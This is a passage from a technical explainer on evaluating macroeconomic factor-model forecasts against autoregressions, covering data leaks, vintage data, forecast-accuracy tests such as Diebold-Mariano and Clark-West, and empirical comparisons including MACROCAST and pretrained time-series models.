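7. Add quarter 41 and repeat, until no outcomes remain to check the forecasts against.

This gives 40 forecasts one quarter ahead and 37 forecasts four quarters ahead. At step 7, a recursive window keeps all the earlier data, while a rolling window drops the oldest quarter each time.

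At each date, step 3 produces a new history of the factors, possibly with a different sign or rotation. The regression has to use the whole history from the latest extraction, because joining the last value from each extraction would mix factors that aren't comparable.

### Common leaks

A leak is any information in the test that the forecaster could not have had at the time.

| Leak | How later information gets in | Usual effect |
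| --- | --- | --- |
| Standardising over the full sample | Later volatility changes a series' weight in the factors | Small, in either direction |
| Extracting the factors once | Loadings reflect later comovement, and smoothers or filled gaps use later values directly | Favours the factor model, especially if loadings changed |
| Choosing series, transformations or the number of factors on later data | The researcher keeps the choices that happened to work | Favours the factor model, sometimes greatly |
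| Estimating on outcomes after the forecast date | At long horizons, the latest predictors don't have outcomes yet | Favours both models, but more so the one with more coefficients |
| Ignoring publication delays | The panel includes figures that agencies had not yet released | Favours the factor model |
| Using revised figures | The latest observations are more accurate than they were at the time | Usually favours both models |

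Even specialists make these mistakes. Margaritella and Stauskas found that the simulation code for one recent forecast test appeared to estimate the factors once, over the whole test period. Neural networks trained on large collections of data can also leak future information, because their training data may include the outcomes they are supposed to forecast.

Gonçalves, McCracken and Perron (2016), in *Tests of Equal Accuracy for Nested Models with Estimated Factors*, measured the effect of publication delays. They forecast the monthly return on American shares, in excess of the Treasury bill rate, with every combination of eight factors from FRED-MD, and compared the resulting 255 models with the historical average return. They first treated each month's factors as known at the end of that month, and then allowed for the usual one-month delay. For 2005 to 2014, the delay raised the lowest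 relative MSE from 0.95 to 0.98. For 1985 to 2014, at least ten models were significantly better than the historical average when the delay was ignored, but only six had a lower MSE than the average when it was included, and only two of those gains were significant.

### Revised data and first releases

Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of GDP within weeks and then revise it repeatedly. In their work on MACROCAST, Carriero and colleagues cite an average revision to annualised growth of more than one percentage point in either direction. A simulated test on today's data therefore uses revisions that a forecaster would not have had at the time. To avoid this, researchers can use vintages, copies of the data as published at each date. The St. Louis Fed keeps an archive of them called ALFRED.

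Testing on revised data doesn't always make the factor model look better than it was in real time. An autoregression depends on the latest figure for one series, while a factor averages over many, which reduces the effect of revision errors that are independent across series. The panel may therefore be most useful in real time, when the target's own latest figure is unreliable. The researcher must also decide whether to score forecasts against the first release or a later figure, and should score both models against the same one.

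Di Bonaventura, Forni and Pattarin (2018), in *The Forecasting Performance of Dynamic Factor Models with Vintage Data*, used 107 monthly American series made up entirely of first releases. They estimated each model on a rolling window of seven years and made 149 forecasts one month ahead, from February 2005 to June 2017. The benchmark was an autoregression with four lags. They compared Stock and Watson's method with Forni and colleagues' one-sided dynamic method, using three rules for the number of factors and 12 selections of series. The first three columns give the range of relative MSEs across the three rules when the panel included every series:

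| Target | Stock and Watson, own lags | Stock and Watson, no own lags | One-sided dynamic method | Best of all 180 variants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial production | 0.93–1.06 | 0.93–1.06 | 0.90–0.98 | 0.79 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.84–0.88 | 0.81–0.87 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.76 |
| Core consumer prices | 1.00–1.15 | 1.03–1.16 | 0.97–1.04 | 0.96 |
| Purchasing managers' index | 0.92–0.99 | 2.17–2.76 | 2.46–3.41 | 0.85 |

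The gain for unemployment is convincing because all 180 variants beat the autoregression. The factors added little for core prices. A factor forecast can do badly without the target's own lags, as it did for the purchasing managers' index.

A panel of first releases still differs from a true vintage. A forecaster in 2015 would have had revised figures for 2010, but this panel keeps the original ones. Keeping them is defensible because the latest predictors in any real forecast are also first releases, and it makes sense to estimate the coefficients on the same kind of data.

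### The choice of benchmark

The same factor forecast can look excellent or useless depending on the benchmark. One alternative to the autoregression is the random walk, which forecasts that the target will keep its latest value. If the target follows an autoregression with one lag and coefficient φ, the random walk's expected squared error is 2σ²/(1 + φ), where σ² is the variance of the unpredictable part. An autoregression estimated from 40 observations has an expected squared error of about 1.05σ² by the k/T rule. Suppose the factor forecast has an error of exactly σ²:

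| φ | Random walk's squared error | Factor forecast relative to random walk | Relative to autoregression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.54σ² | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 1.11σ² | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 1.03σ² | 0.975 | 0.95 |

The random walk is very easy to beat for output growth, where φ is fairly low. It can be harder to beat than the autoregression for interest rates or unemployment in levels, because it has no coefficients to estimate.

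An autoregression with too few lags is also a weak benchmark. Suppose the target depends on its last two values, with a coefficient of 0.3 on the second. Leaving out the second lag raises the MSE by 10%, so a factor equation that includes both lags would have a relative MSE of about 0.91 even if its factors were useless. Choosing the autoregression's lags with BIC reduces this problem, though BIC may still choose too few in a short sample. If the target is trending, the researcher should also try a benchmark that adapts to the trend. For Slovenian core inflation, switching to such a benchmark raised the best model's relative MSE from 0.32 to 0.71.

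### The Diebold-Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano's test (1995) asks whether the difference in MSE could be due to chance. For each date, the researcher subtracts the factor model's squared error from the autoregression's. The test statistic is the average of these differences divided by its standard error. Here is an invented example with eight forecasts one quarter ahead:

| Quarter | Autoregression's error | Factor model's error | Difference in squared errors | Squared difference between forecasts | Sum of last two columns |
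| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 4 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 7 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 8 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.07 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Average | | | 0.060 | 0.058 | 0.118 |

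The relative MSE is 0.71. The differences in squared errors have an average of 0.060 and a standard deviation of 0.176, so the standard error of the average is 0.176/√8 = 0.062 and the test statistic is 0.060/0.062 = 0.96.

With few forecasts, the original test finds significant differences too often. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a correction in 1997. With P forecasts at horizon h, they multiply the statistic by

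√[(P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P) / P]

and compare the result with a t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom. Here the factor is √(7/8) = 0.94, which lowers the statistic to 0.90. The one-sided 5% threshold is 1.89, so a 29% reduction in MSE is not significant. Most of it comes from the fourth quarter, and without that quarter the relative MSE would be 0.91.

At longer horizons the forecast errors overlap, so the variance of the average must also include the covariances between differences up to h − 1 periods apart. The correction is also larger, multiplying the statistic by 0.82 for 20 forecasts four quarters ahead.

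### When the factor model contains the autoregression

If the factors' coefficients are zero, the factor model reduces to the autoregression. The autoregression is therefore nested in the factor model, which makes the Diebold-Mariano test misleading.

If the factors are useless, the factor model still estimates their coefficients, which adds noise to its forecasts. With 40 observations, five coefficients in the factor model and two in the autoregression, the factor model's expected MSE relative to the autoregression's is about 1.125/1.05 = 1.07. The Diebold-Mariano test uses a relative MSE of 1 as its null hypothesis, so it is biased against the factor model when used to test whether the factors are useless. In this example, a relative MSE of 1.00 would be mild evidence that the factors contain information.

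Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct for this. If e is the autoregression's error and D is its forecast minus the factor model's, the difference in squared errors equals

−2eD − D².

When the factors are useless, the first term averages about zero, but the second is never positive. Clark and West add D² back, as in the last column of the table, and test whether the average is above zero. In the example, this average is 0.118 with a standard error of 0.074, so the statistic is 1.58. That exceeds the 10% threshold of 1.282 but not the 5% threshold of 1.645. Eight forecasts are too few to trust these thresholds, but the example shows how much the adjustment can change the statistic.

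Clark and West ran 48 sets of simulations with useless extra predictors. A test at the 10% level should have wrongly found them useful 10% of the time. The typical rate was about 8% with the adjustment and below 1% with the unadjusted Diebold-Mariano test. A nonsignificant Diebold-Mariano result is therefore weak evidence that the factors contain no information.

Most forecasters want to know whether including the factors will make their forecasts more accurate, though, and the adjusted test is only of whether the true coefficients on the factors are zero. The coefficients may well be nonzero but too small to be worth estimating, so a factor model can pass the Clark-West test with a relative MSE above 1. Clark and McCracken (2009), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, developed a bootstrap test of whether the two forecasts are equally accurate in a sample of the given size. With 40 observations,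 a factor model with five coefficients and an autoregression with two would be equally accurate if the factors reduced the error variance by about 7%. Someone deciding which forecast to use needs the bootstrap test, or at least the unadjusted relative MSE alongside the Clark-West result.

### Tests with estimated factors

MSE-F and ENC-F are also common statistics for nested models. MSE-F is the number of forecasts times the difference in MSE, divided by the factor model's MSE. ENC-F replaces the difference in MSE with half of Clark and West's adjusted average. It tests whether the autoregression's forecast encompasses the factor forecast, meaning that combining the two would not improve on the autoregression's forecast. Neither statistic follows a normal distribution, so researchers use special tables, such as those for encompassing tests in Clark and McCracken's *Tests of Equal Forecast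 Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models* (2000).

These tables assume that the forecaster observes the predictors. Gonçalves and colleagues proved that they remain valid for factors re-estimated at every date if N is large relative to √T. However, estimating the factors makes real gains harder to detect. In simulations with 50 periods, half of them used for testing, MSE-F detected a useful factor 49% of the time when the factor was known. When the factor was estimated, the detection rate fell to 38% with ten series but only to 47% with 50 series.

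Jean-Yves Pitarakis's *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (2020) allows nested models to be compared using ordinary normal thresholds. When the factors are useless, the two models' errors become identical, so the difference in squared errors has almost no variance. The paper therefore compares the two MSEs over different parts of the test period. With 40 forecasts, for example, the researcher might average the autoregression's squared errors over all 40 and the factor model's over the first 26, so that the difference keeps the usual sampling variation. A related encompassing test uses every forecast but splits the test period into two unequal parts and gives each part the same weight.

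Margaritella and Stauskas proved that these tests also work with estimated factors, even fairly weak ones, as long as the factors' strength α exceeds 0.5. *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions with an Application to the novel EA-MD-QD* (2025) extends the approach to factors estimated by averaging across series instead of by principal components.

Margaritella and Stauskas applied four such tests to one-month forecasts of 14 series from FRED-MD, using data from 1960 to 2024. They recommend giving the most weight to the encompassing test, which was significant at the 5% level for nine series, including unemployment, payrolls, industrial production and consumer prices. At least one of the four tests was significant for 13 series. However, the benchmark had only one lag, so the factors' apparent contribution may partly reflect persistence that more lags of each series would have captured.

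Changes in volatility are a bigger concern. Comparing different parts of the test period is fair only if errors have roughly the same variance throughout, and a period ending in 2024 has the pandemic near its end. One of the accuracy tests averages the autoregression's errors over the whole period but the factor model's over only the first 65%, so only the autoregression's average includes the pandemic. That test was significant for 11 of the 14 series. Another test covers less of the period for the autoregression than for the factor model. It was significant for only two series, a bond yield and an interest rate spread, both of which were more volatile in earlier decades. Changing volatility alone would tend to produce this pattern. The encompassing test has a milder form of the problem, because the first 40% of the forecasts get half the weight.

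### What 20 or 40 forecasts can detect

Short samples leave few forecasts for testing. The next table gives the true reduction in MSE that each test would detect about half the time at the 5% level. The calculation is rough and assumes known coefficients and independent, normally distributed errors.

| Forecasts | Diebold-Mariano | Clark-West |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 46% | 16% |
| 40 | 25% | 7% |
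| 100 | 10% | 3% |

With 20 forecasts, the Diebold-Mariano test will usually fail to detect a one-third gain in accuracy. The Clark-West test is much more sensitive, but it tests only whether the factors contain any information. At longer horizons, overlapping forecast errors make testing even harder.

The simulations by Gonçalves and colleagues, which include estimation error, give similar results. Their factor would reduce the MSE by about 10% if the coefficients were known. With 100 series and half the sample used for testing, the tests detected it this often:

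| Periods | Forecasts | MSE-F | ENC-F | ENC-F when the factor is useless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 12 | 28% | 37% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 25 | 48% | 60% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 50 | 73% | 87% | 6.0% |
| 200 | 100 | 92% | 99% | 5.5% |

In a sample of 50 quarters, MSE-F detects a gain that many forecasters would consider worthwhile at most about half the time. Starting the test earlier provides more forecasts, but the first ones rely on badly estimated coefficients.

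### Winners by chance

Researchers usually test several factor models, varying the number of factors, the lags, the series and the estimation method, and the best result usually gets the attention. If 20 models were no more accurate than the autoregression and their test results were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

When many models are compared, the lowest relative MSE can also look impressive by chance. In the euro-area inflation tests with 24 forecasts, the relative MSE had a standard error of about 0.18. If 20 models were truly no better than the autoregression and their results were independent, the lowest relative MSE would average about 0.66. Similar models tend to succeed and fail together, which reduces the effect, but even with a correlation of 0.8 between their results, the lowest would average about 0.85.

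Hubrich and West (2008), in *Forecast Evaluation of Small Nested Model Sets*, propose testing all the models against the benchmark at once. One of their methods calculates the Clark-West statistic for each model and compares the largest with a higher threshold. For ten models with independent results, the 5% threshold would rise from 1.645 to about 2.57. This works only if the researcher counts every model tried, including those left out of the published tables.

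Looking at the typical model instead of the best one also helps. For core consumer prices, only about 10% of the variants of Stock and Watson's method and about 30% of the variants of the dynamic method outperformed the autoregression, though Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that both methods do. The best of the 180 variants reduced the MSE by 4%, and a forecaster in 2005 could not have known which one it would be.

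## How factor forecasts have compared with autoregressions

Factor forecasts have beaten autoregressions by a wide margin in some tests and by almost nothing in others. In Stock and Watson's diffusion-index article, the factor model cut the MSE for industrial production a year ahead by 43%. In June 2026, Carriero and colleagues published a test of MACROCAST that included a similar factor model, and it did slightly worse than an autoregression for the same series a year ahead. The two tests differ in almost every respect:

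| | 1970–1998 test | 1999–2024 test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets | Four measures of US real activity and four US price indexes | 123 monthly US series |
| Panel | Up to 215 series | 112 to 126 series |
| Data | Revised, as of May 1999 | As published at each date |
| Quantity forecast | Average growth or inflation over the next h months | Value in one month, h months ahead |
| Autoregression | Zero to six lags, chosen by BIC | One lag |
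| Horizons | 6, 12 and 24 months | 0 to 12 months |
| Measure | Relative MSE | Relative RMSE |

Eickmeier and Ziegler (2006), in *How good are dynamic factor models at forecasting output and inflation?*, collected 45,111 relative RMSEs from 46 studies. After they removed outliers, the average was 0.981, but most of these figures compare factor models with something other than an autoregression. Against autoregressions and closely related models, the average was 0.998.

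### Output and employment

Stock and Watson's most general factor model, which uses BIC to choose its factors and lags, beat the autoregression for all four measures of real activity at every horizon. The last three columns show results for a simpler version that always uses two factors, plus own lags chosen by BIC. All figures are relative MSEs.

| Target | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | Two factors, 6 | Two factors, 12 | Two factors, 24 |
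| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial production | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Personal income | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Payroll employment | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The autoregression's RMSE for 12-month growth in industrial production was 4.9 percentage points, and the factor model's was about 3.7. Two factors were enough for most of the gain, and a two-factor model forecast employment better than one with the number of factors selected by BIC.

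The ratios are imprecise. The ratio of 0.57 for industrial production 12 months ahead has a standard error of 0.27, because 28 years of overlapping forecasts contain only about 28 separate yearly outcomes. Stock and Watson also estimated the best weighted average of the two forecasts. At 12 months, the weight on the factor forecast ranged from 0.63 for employment to 0.99 for sales and was always more than three standard errors above zero. This is clearer evidence that the factors contained information the autoregression lacked, though the size of the gain is uncertain.

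Stock and Watson also compared the general factor model with a small vector autoregression and a regression on 11 leading indicators, such as housing permits and interest rate spreads. The factor model beat both of these and the autoregression in 10 of the 12 combinations of target and horizon. The leading indicators did better for employment at 6 and 12 months. At six months, their relative MSE was 0.75, against 0.94 for the factor model. Two years ahead, the leading indicators did worse than the autoregression for all four targets. Stock and Watson thought their leading-indicator results were too favourable, because researchers had picked those indicators for their performance over the same decades.

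In the 46 studies, gains for output were much smaller. Against autoregressions and related models, factor forecasts of real activity had an average relative RMSE of 0.967, or about a 6% reduction in MSE.

The 1999–2024 test comes closest to a forecaster's real situation. At each monthly date, Carriero and colleagues used the data available at the time, which ran to the previous month. Their "one month ahead" therefore means two months after the latest data, and "zero months" means the current month. They scored each forecast against the figure published about six months after the target month, and left out forecasts for the first half of 2020. Their factor model used Bai and Ng's IC_p2 to choose up to eight factors, and BIC to choose the lags. These are its relative RMSEs:

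| Target | 0 months | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payroll employment | 0.977 | 0.873 | 0.913 | 0.935 | 0.999 | 1.022 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.011 | 0.938 | 0.974 | 0.994 | 1.013 | 1.001 |
| Industrial production | 0.964 | 0.967 | 1.016 | 1.018 | 1.011 | 1.023 |
| Capacity utilisation | 0.953 | 1.003 | 1.008 | 1.004 | 1.009 | 1.012 |

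The factors improved forecasts of the labour market up to six months ahead, but forecasts of production only one or two months ahead. The one-month-ahead gains for payrolls and unemployment were significant at the 1% level. Some of the gain for payrolls may come from the weak benchmark. Monthly job growth is noisy and persistent, so an autoregression with several lags would average out some of the noise.

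The two tests gave closer results for employment than for industrial production. For employment six months ahead, the RMSE ratio was 0.97 for Stock and Watson's general model and 0.935 for the model in the 1999–2024 test. The corresponding ratios for industrial production were 0.83 and 1.02.

### Inflation

Price forecasts needed a different model. The next table gives relative MSEs. The first three columns are again for Stock and Watson's general version, and the last three are for a version with one factor and own lags chosen by BIC.

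| Target | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | One factor, 6 | One factor, 12 | One factor, 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer prices | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Consumption deflator | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Core consumer prices | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Producer prices | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Forecasts with one factor were usually more accurate than those with the number of factors chosen by BIC. They also beat the small vector autoregression, the leading indicators and a Phillips curve (which predicts inflation from unemployment) in 11 of the 12 cases. For consumer prices a year ahead, using one factor lowered the RMSE from 2.1 percentage points to about 1.7. In related work, Stock and Watson lowered the MSE by roughly another 10% by extracting the factor only from series on real activity.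 But they used the same forecasts to find that one factor worked best and to judge how well it worked, so the first three columns show more reliably what someone could have achieved at the time.

Own lags were essential for forecasting prices. Without them, the relative MSE 12 months ahead rose to 1.30 for consumer prices and 2.40 for producer prices. The target is average future inflation minus the latest month's inflation, so it will probably be negative if the latest month's inflation was unusually high. An equation can use this pattern only if it includes recent inflation. For real activity, leaving out the own lags made little difference.

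Eickmeier and Ziegler's meta-analysis is much less favourable to factor models. For inflation, they found an average RMSE of 1.026 relative to autoregressions and related models, so factor forecasts were on average worse than the benchmark. One reason is that they tried to include every published result, good or bad. Their sample has 864 results from Stock and Watson's article, and many of those from models without lags of the forecast variable would have raised the average. A forecaster who avoids such models should do better than 1.026, but Stock and Watson's best ratios are still not typical.

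The real-time results lie in between. For the 18 series in the price group, the factor model's median relative RMSE was about 0.95 one month ahead and 1.00 at three months and beyond. For most of these series, the target was the change in inflation in a single month, which is mostly noise.

The most recent evidence on consumer prices comes from Cubadda and colleagues, who forecast them with five penalised regressions on the FRED-MD series. These are not factor models, but they show whether the panel contains useful information. The table gives the range of their RMSEs relative to an autoregression with one lag:

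| Forecast period | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1990–2019 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.01–1.02 |
| 2020–2021 | 0.84–1.29 | 1.05 | 0.97–1.21 | 0.98–1.03 |
| 2022–2025 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.98 |

The panel improved forecasts one month ahead both before the pandemic and during the later surge and fall in inflation. The results for 2020–2021 range widely, but they cover only 24 months, so they are weak evidence of which method is best.

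### Interest rates, housing and other series

The factor model did worst against the autoregression on interest rates. For the federal funds rate, the central bank's main policy rate, the model's relative RMSE was 1.576 one month ahead, which makes its MSE about two and a half times the autoregression's. The relative RMSE fell to 1.130 at three months and 1.04 from six months on. Across all the interest and exchange rates, the median relative RMSE was 1.059 at one month and 1.096 at three.

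A large vector autoregression failed in almost the same way, with 1.557 for the federal funds rate one month ahead. Carriero and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fitting such persistent series in a model of the whole panel. The long estimation window may also have contributed, because it includes the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the rate changed by far more in a typical month than it did after 1999. Coefficients fitted to those years could produce forecasts that moved too much.

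Housing starts and permits were the other exception, as the factor model forecast them better than the autoregression at shorter horizons. The median relative RMSE was 0.936 at one month and 0.961 at six, but rose to 1.023 at 12. For money and credit series, the factor model's RMSE stayed within 1% of the autoregression's at every horizon. For share prices, the factor model was always slightly worse.

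Most of these gains are hard to distinguish from chance in a single series. The factor model improved significantly on the autoregression, at the 10% level, for no more than half of the series in any of the eight groups.

### Countries outside the United States

Early results for other countries were disappointing. Studies of Germany, Canada and the euro area found small gains or none, and this was part of the reason for the meta-analysis. Eickmeier and Ziegler's average relative RMSEs, against all benchmarks, were:

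| | Output | Inflation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.978 | 0.955 |
| United Kingdom | 0.990 | 1.055 |
| Euro area and its members | 1.002 | 0.940 |
| Other countries | 1.008 | 1.070 |

The last group includes Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Brazil, Chile, and countries in central and eastern Europe.

These averages mix different benchmarks and methods, so Eickmeier and Ziegler also ran a regression to separate the influences. With other features of the studies held constant, the relative RMSE for output was 0.07 higher in the euro area than in the United States, and 0.03 higher in the United Kingdom. For inflation, it was 0.05 higher in the United Kingdom and 0.07 higher in the other countries. The euro area and the United States did not differ significantly for inflation.

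The published version, Eickmeier and Ziegler's *How successful are dynamic factor models at forecasting output and inflation?* (2008), differs from the 2006 version on inflation. It reports that factor models predict inflation better in the euro area than in the United States, as the simple averages in the 2006 version had already suggested. Both versions report that factor models forecast output better in the United States than in the euro area.

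Later results are just as mixed. Hindrayanto and colleagues' principal components model beat an autoregression for GDP growth in Italy but not in Germany, and Banerjee and colleagues' results for the euro area and Slovenia varied widely depending on the variable being forecast. American results may therefore not carry over to other countries, especially for output.

### How the design of a study affects its result

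The results of the 46 studies depended heavily on the benchmark. The average relative RMSE of factor forecasts was 0.900 against random walks, 0.938 against regressions on a few indicators and 0.968 against small vector autoregressions. It was 1.020 against other methods that use many series, such as ridge regression or averages of many forecasts.

The next table gives Eickmeier and Ziegler's estimates of how other features of a study changed the relative RMSE. A negative number means a better factor forecast. Bold figures remain significant at the 5% level when the calculation allows for correlation between results from the same study.

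| Feature | Output | Inflation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more quarter of horizon | **+0.01** | 0.00 |
| Twice as many series in the panel | −0.01 | **−0.01** |
| Rolling instead of recursive window | **−0.10** | **−0.16** |
| Quarterly instead of monthly data | −0.02 | **−0.10** |
| Forni and colleagues' dynamic method instead of principal components | **−0.08** | **−0.12** |
| Kapetanios and Marcellino's state-space method instead of principal components | **−0.18** | −0.03 |

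Larger panels helped, but doubling the number of series lowered the relative RMSE by only about 0.01. Rolling windows had a much larger effect, which Eickmeier and Ziegler attribute to structural breaks that make old data misleading. The dynamic methods also did well, though this may be because researchers tune more complicated methods more carefully. The 2008 version concludes only that the estimation method "may matter".

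Longer samples also seemed to help, but this effect was no longer significant once the calculation allowed for results from the same study being similar. The inventors of factor methods got better results than other researchers for output and worse results for inflation, but this possible bias was also no longer significant after the same adjustment.

All of these estimates deserve some scepticism. Four of the 46 studies supplied more than half of the original results, and one of them supplied over 9,000. The features in the regression explain only 13% of the variation in relative RMSE for output and 17% for inflation.

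### Other models that use many series

Beating an autoregression is not enough if another model does better with the same data. The 1999–2024 test included four alternatives to the factor model. The table gives median relative RMSEs over all 123 series:

| Model | 0 months | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factor model | 0.977 | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
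| Bayesian vector autoregression | 1.007 | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| Moirai2-Small | 0.984 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.003 |
| MACROCAST | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

The Bayesian vector autoregression predicts every series from six lags of all the series, and uses a prior to pull its thousands of coefficients towards simple values. The factor model had a lower median relative RMSE at every horizon, but the vector autoregression was better for some important targets. For unemployment one month ahead, its relative RMSE was 0.814, compared with 0.938 for the factor model. The Bayesian model beat the autoregression for 53% of the series one month ahead but only 17% at 12 months.

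Chronos-2 and Moirai2-Small are neural networks trained on large collections of time series from many fields. A forecaster can apply them without estimating anything, but their training data may contain information about the values being forecast, which would make their forecasts look more accurate than they would have been in real time. Carriero and colleagues avoided this by training MACROCAST on simulated series and then adjusting it at each forecast date using only data available by then. Most of the data for this adjustment were simulated from factor models, vector autoregressions and autoregressions, so MACROCAST is partly based on the models it is compared with.

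MACROCAST beat the autoregression for 86% of the series one month ahead. For payrolls, its RMSE relative to the autoregression was 0.747 at one month and 0.900 at 12 months, compared with 0.873 and 1.022 for the factor model. The typical difference between the two models was much smaller, with median relative RMSEs at one month of 0.971 for MACROCAST and 0.979 for the factor model. Carriero and colleagues both designed and tested MACROCAST, so a test by other researchers would be valuable.

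Pretrained models have improved quickly. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, tested six, mostly from an earlier generation, on the same database. Only three were competitive with an autoregression, and these were about as accurate as, or slightly less accurate than, factor models and Bayesian vector autoregressions. They also occasionally produced unreasonable forecasts. At short horizons, their errors were almost uncorrelated with those of the econometric models, so combining the two kinds gave the most accurate and reliable forecasts. A factor model can therefore be useful in a combination even when it isn't the best single model.

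### Why the gains grow with the horizon in one test and fade in the other

Stock and Watson concluded that factor forecasts do relatively better at longer horizons. In the 1999–2024 test, however, the factor model's median gain disappeared between the one-month and three-month horizons. The contrast could be due to differences between the tests in the quantity being forecast, the benchmark, the use of revised data and the period.

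Stock and Watson's results are less regular across horizons than their summary suggests. For the four real variables, the general model's average relative MSE was 0.76 at six months, 0.68 at 12 and 0.69 at 24. For prices it hardly changed, from 0.84 to 0.81. Only the one-factor price forecasts improved steadily, from 0.82 to 0.66. Still, none of these figures shows the gains disappearing as they did in the later test.

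The quantity being forecast can produce both patterns in the same economy. Suppose monthly growth is the sum of a factor and some noise. The factor has a variance of 1 and an autocorrelation of 0.9, and the noise has a variance of 4 and is unpredictable. One forecaster knows the factor's latest value, and the other uses an autoregression with one lag. Both know the true coefficients. The relative RMSE of the factor forecast is then:

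| Months ahead | Growth in that month alone | Average growth up to that month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Growth in a single month a year from now is almost all noise, and the factor will have mostly changed by then. Averaging growth over the 12 months reduces the variance of the noise from 4 to 0.33 and includes the early months, when the factor's current value still matters. For averages, the gain from knowing the factor therefore grows at first as the horizon lengthens, then declines slowly. Using more lags in the autoregression would shrink all the gains but leave the same pattern. Stock and Watson forecast averages, while Carriero and colleagues forecast single months.

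Two other results from the 1999–2024 test fit this explanation. The pretrained models also lost nearly all of their median gain by 12 months, which suggests that the targets were hard to predict that far ahead. Housing starts and permits, which the test forecast in log levels instead of monthly changes, are less dominated by noise, and the factor model's gains for them lasted for six months. Chronos-2's gains for housing grew with the horizon, as its ratio fell from 0.884 at one month to 0.762 at 12, though its training data may have included some of these observations.

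Estimation error can explain why the factor model's median relative RMSE is slightly above 1. McCracken and Ng found eight factors in this database. Under the k/T rule, adding eight useless factors would raise the MSE by 1.0% to 1.6% with the 490 to 790 months of data available. This would give a relative RMSE of 1.005 to 1.008, close to the medians of 1.004 to 1.007 in the test.

The benchmark cannot explain the conflict, because the later test used the weaker one, which should have made its gains larger.

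Revised data probably explain little of the change in pattern. Revisions mostly affect the latest observations, which matter most for short-horizon forecasts, yet the gains survived at short horizons. Cubadda and colleagues used revised data and single-month targets, and their gains for inflation before 2020 also disappeared by the 12-month horizon. Revisions may still have made Stock and Watson's gains somewhat larger at every horizon.

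The forecast period is harder to rule out as an explanation for the differing results. Stock and Watson's forecasts cover the deep recessions and high inflation of the 1970s and early 1980s, and factor models have often done worse since 1985. In Giovannelli and Proietti's forecasts for 1985 to 2010, for example, the first five components helped predict industrial production one quarter ahead but not four quarters ahead. But Eickmeier and Ziegler found that in studies up to 2006, the gains in forecasting output also shrank at longer horizons, so this pattern did not begin in the later years.

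The difference in targets is the best-supported explanation for the opposite patterns, and the difference in period probably explains part of the smaller gains overall. Because the tests differ in all four respects at once, we cannot tell from them how much each difference contributed. Forecasting average growth over 12 months with the 1999–2024 data would give a much better answer. The later test is weak evidence against using factors to forecast growth over the coming year, because it did not forecast that quantity.

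### Results by variable and horizon

This table reports relative RMSEs, so the MSE ratios from the 1970–1998 test are converted to square roots. The rows for that test use the general model with factors and lags chosen by BIC. Rows for groups of series show the group's median.

| Variable | Test | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial production | 1970–1998 | – | – | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
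| Industrial production | 1999–2024 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | – |
| Payroll employment | 1970–1998 | – | – | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Payroll employment | 1999–2024 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.02 | – |
| Unemployment rate | 1999–2024 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | – |
| Personal income | 1970–1998 | – | – | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 1970–1998 | – | – | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
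| Housing starts and permits | 1999–2024 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.02 | – |
| Consumer prices | 1970–1998 | – | – | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
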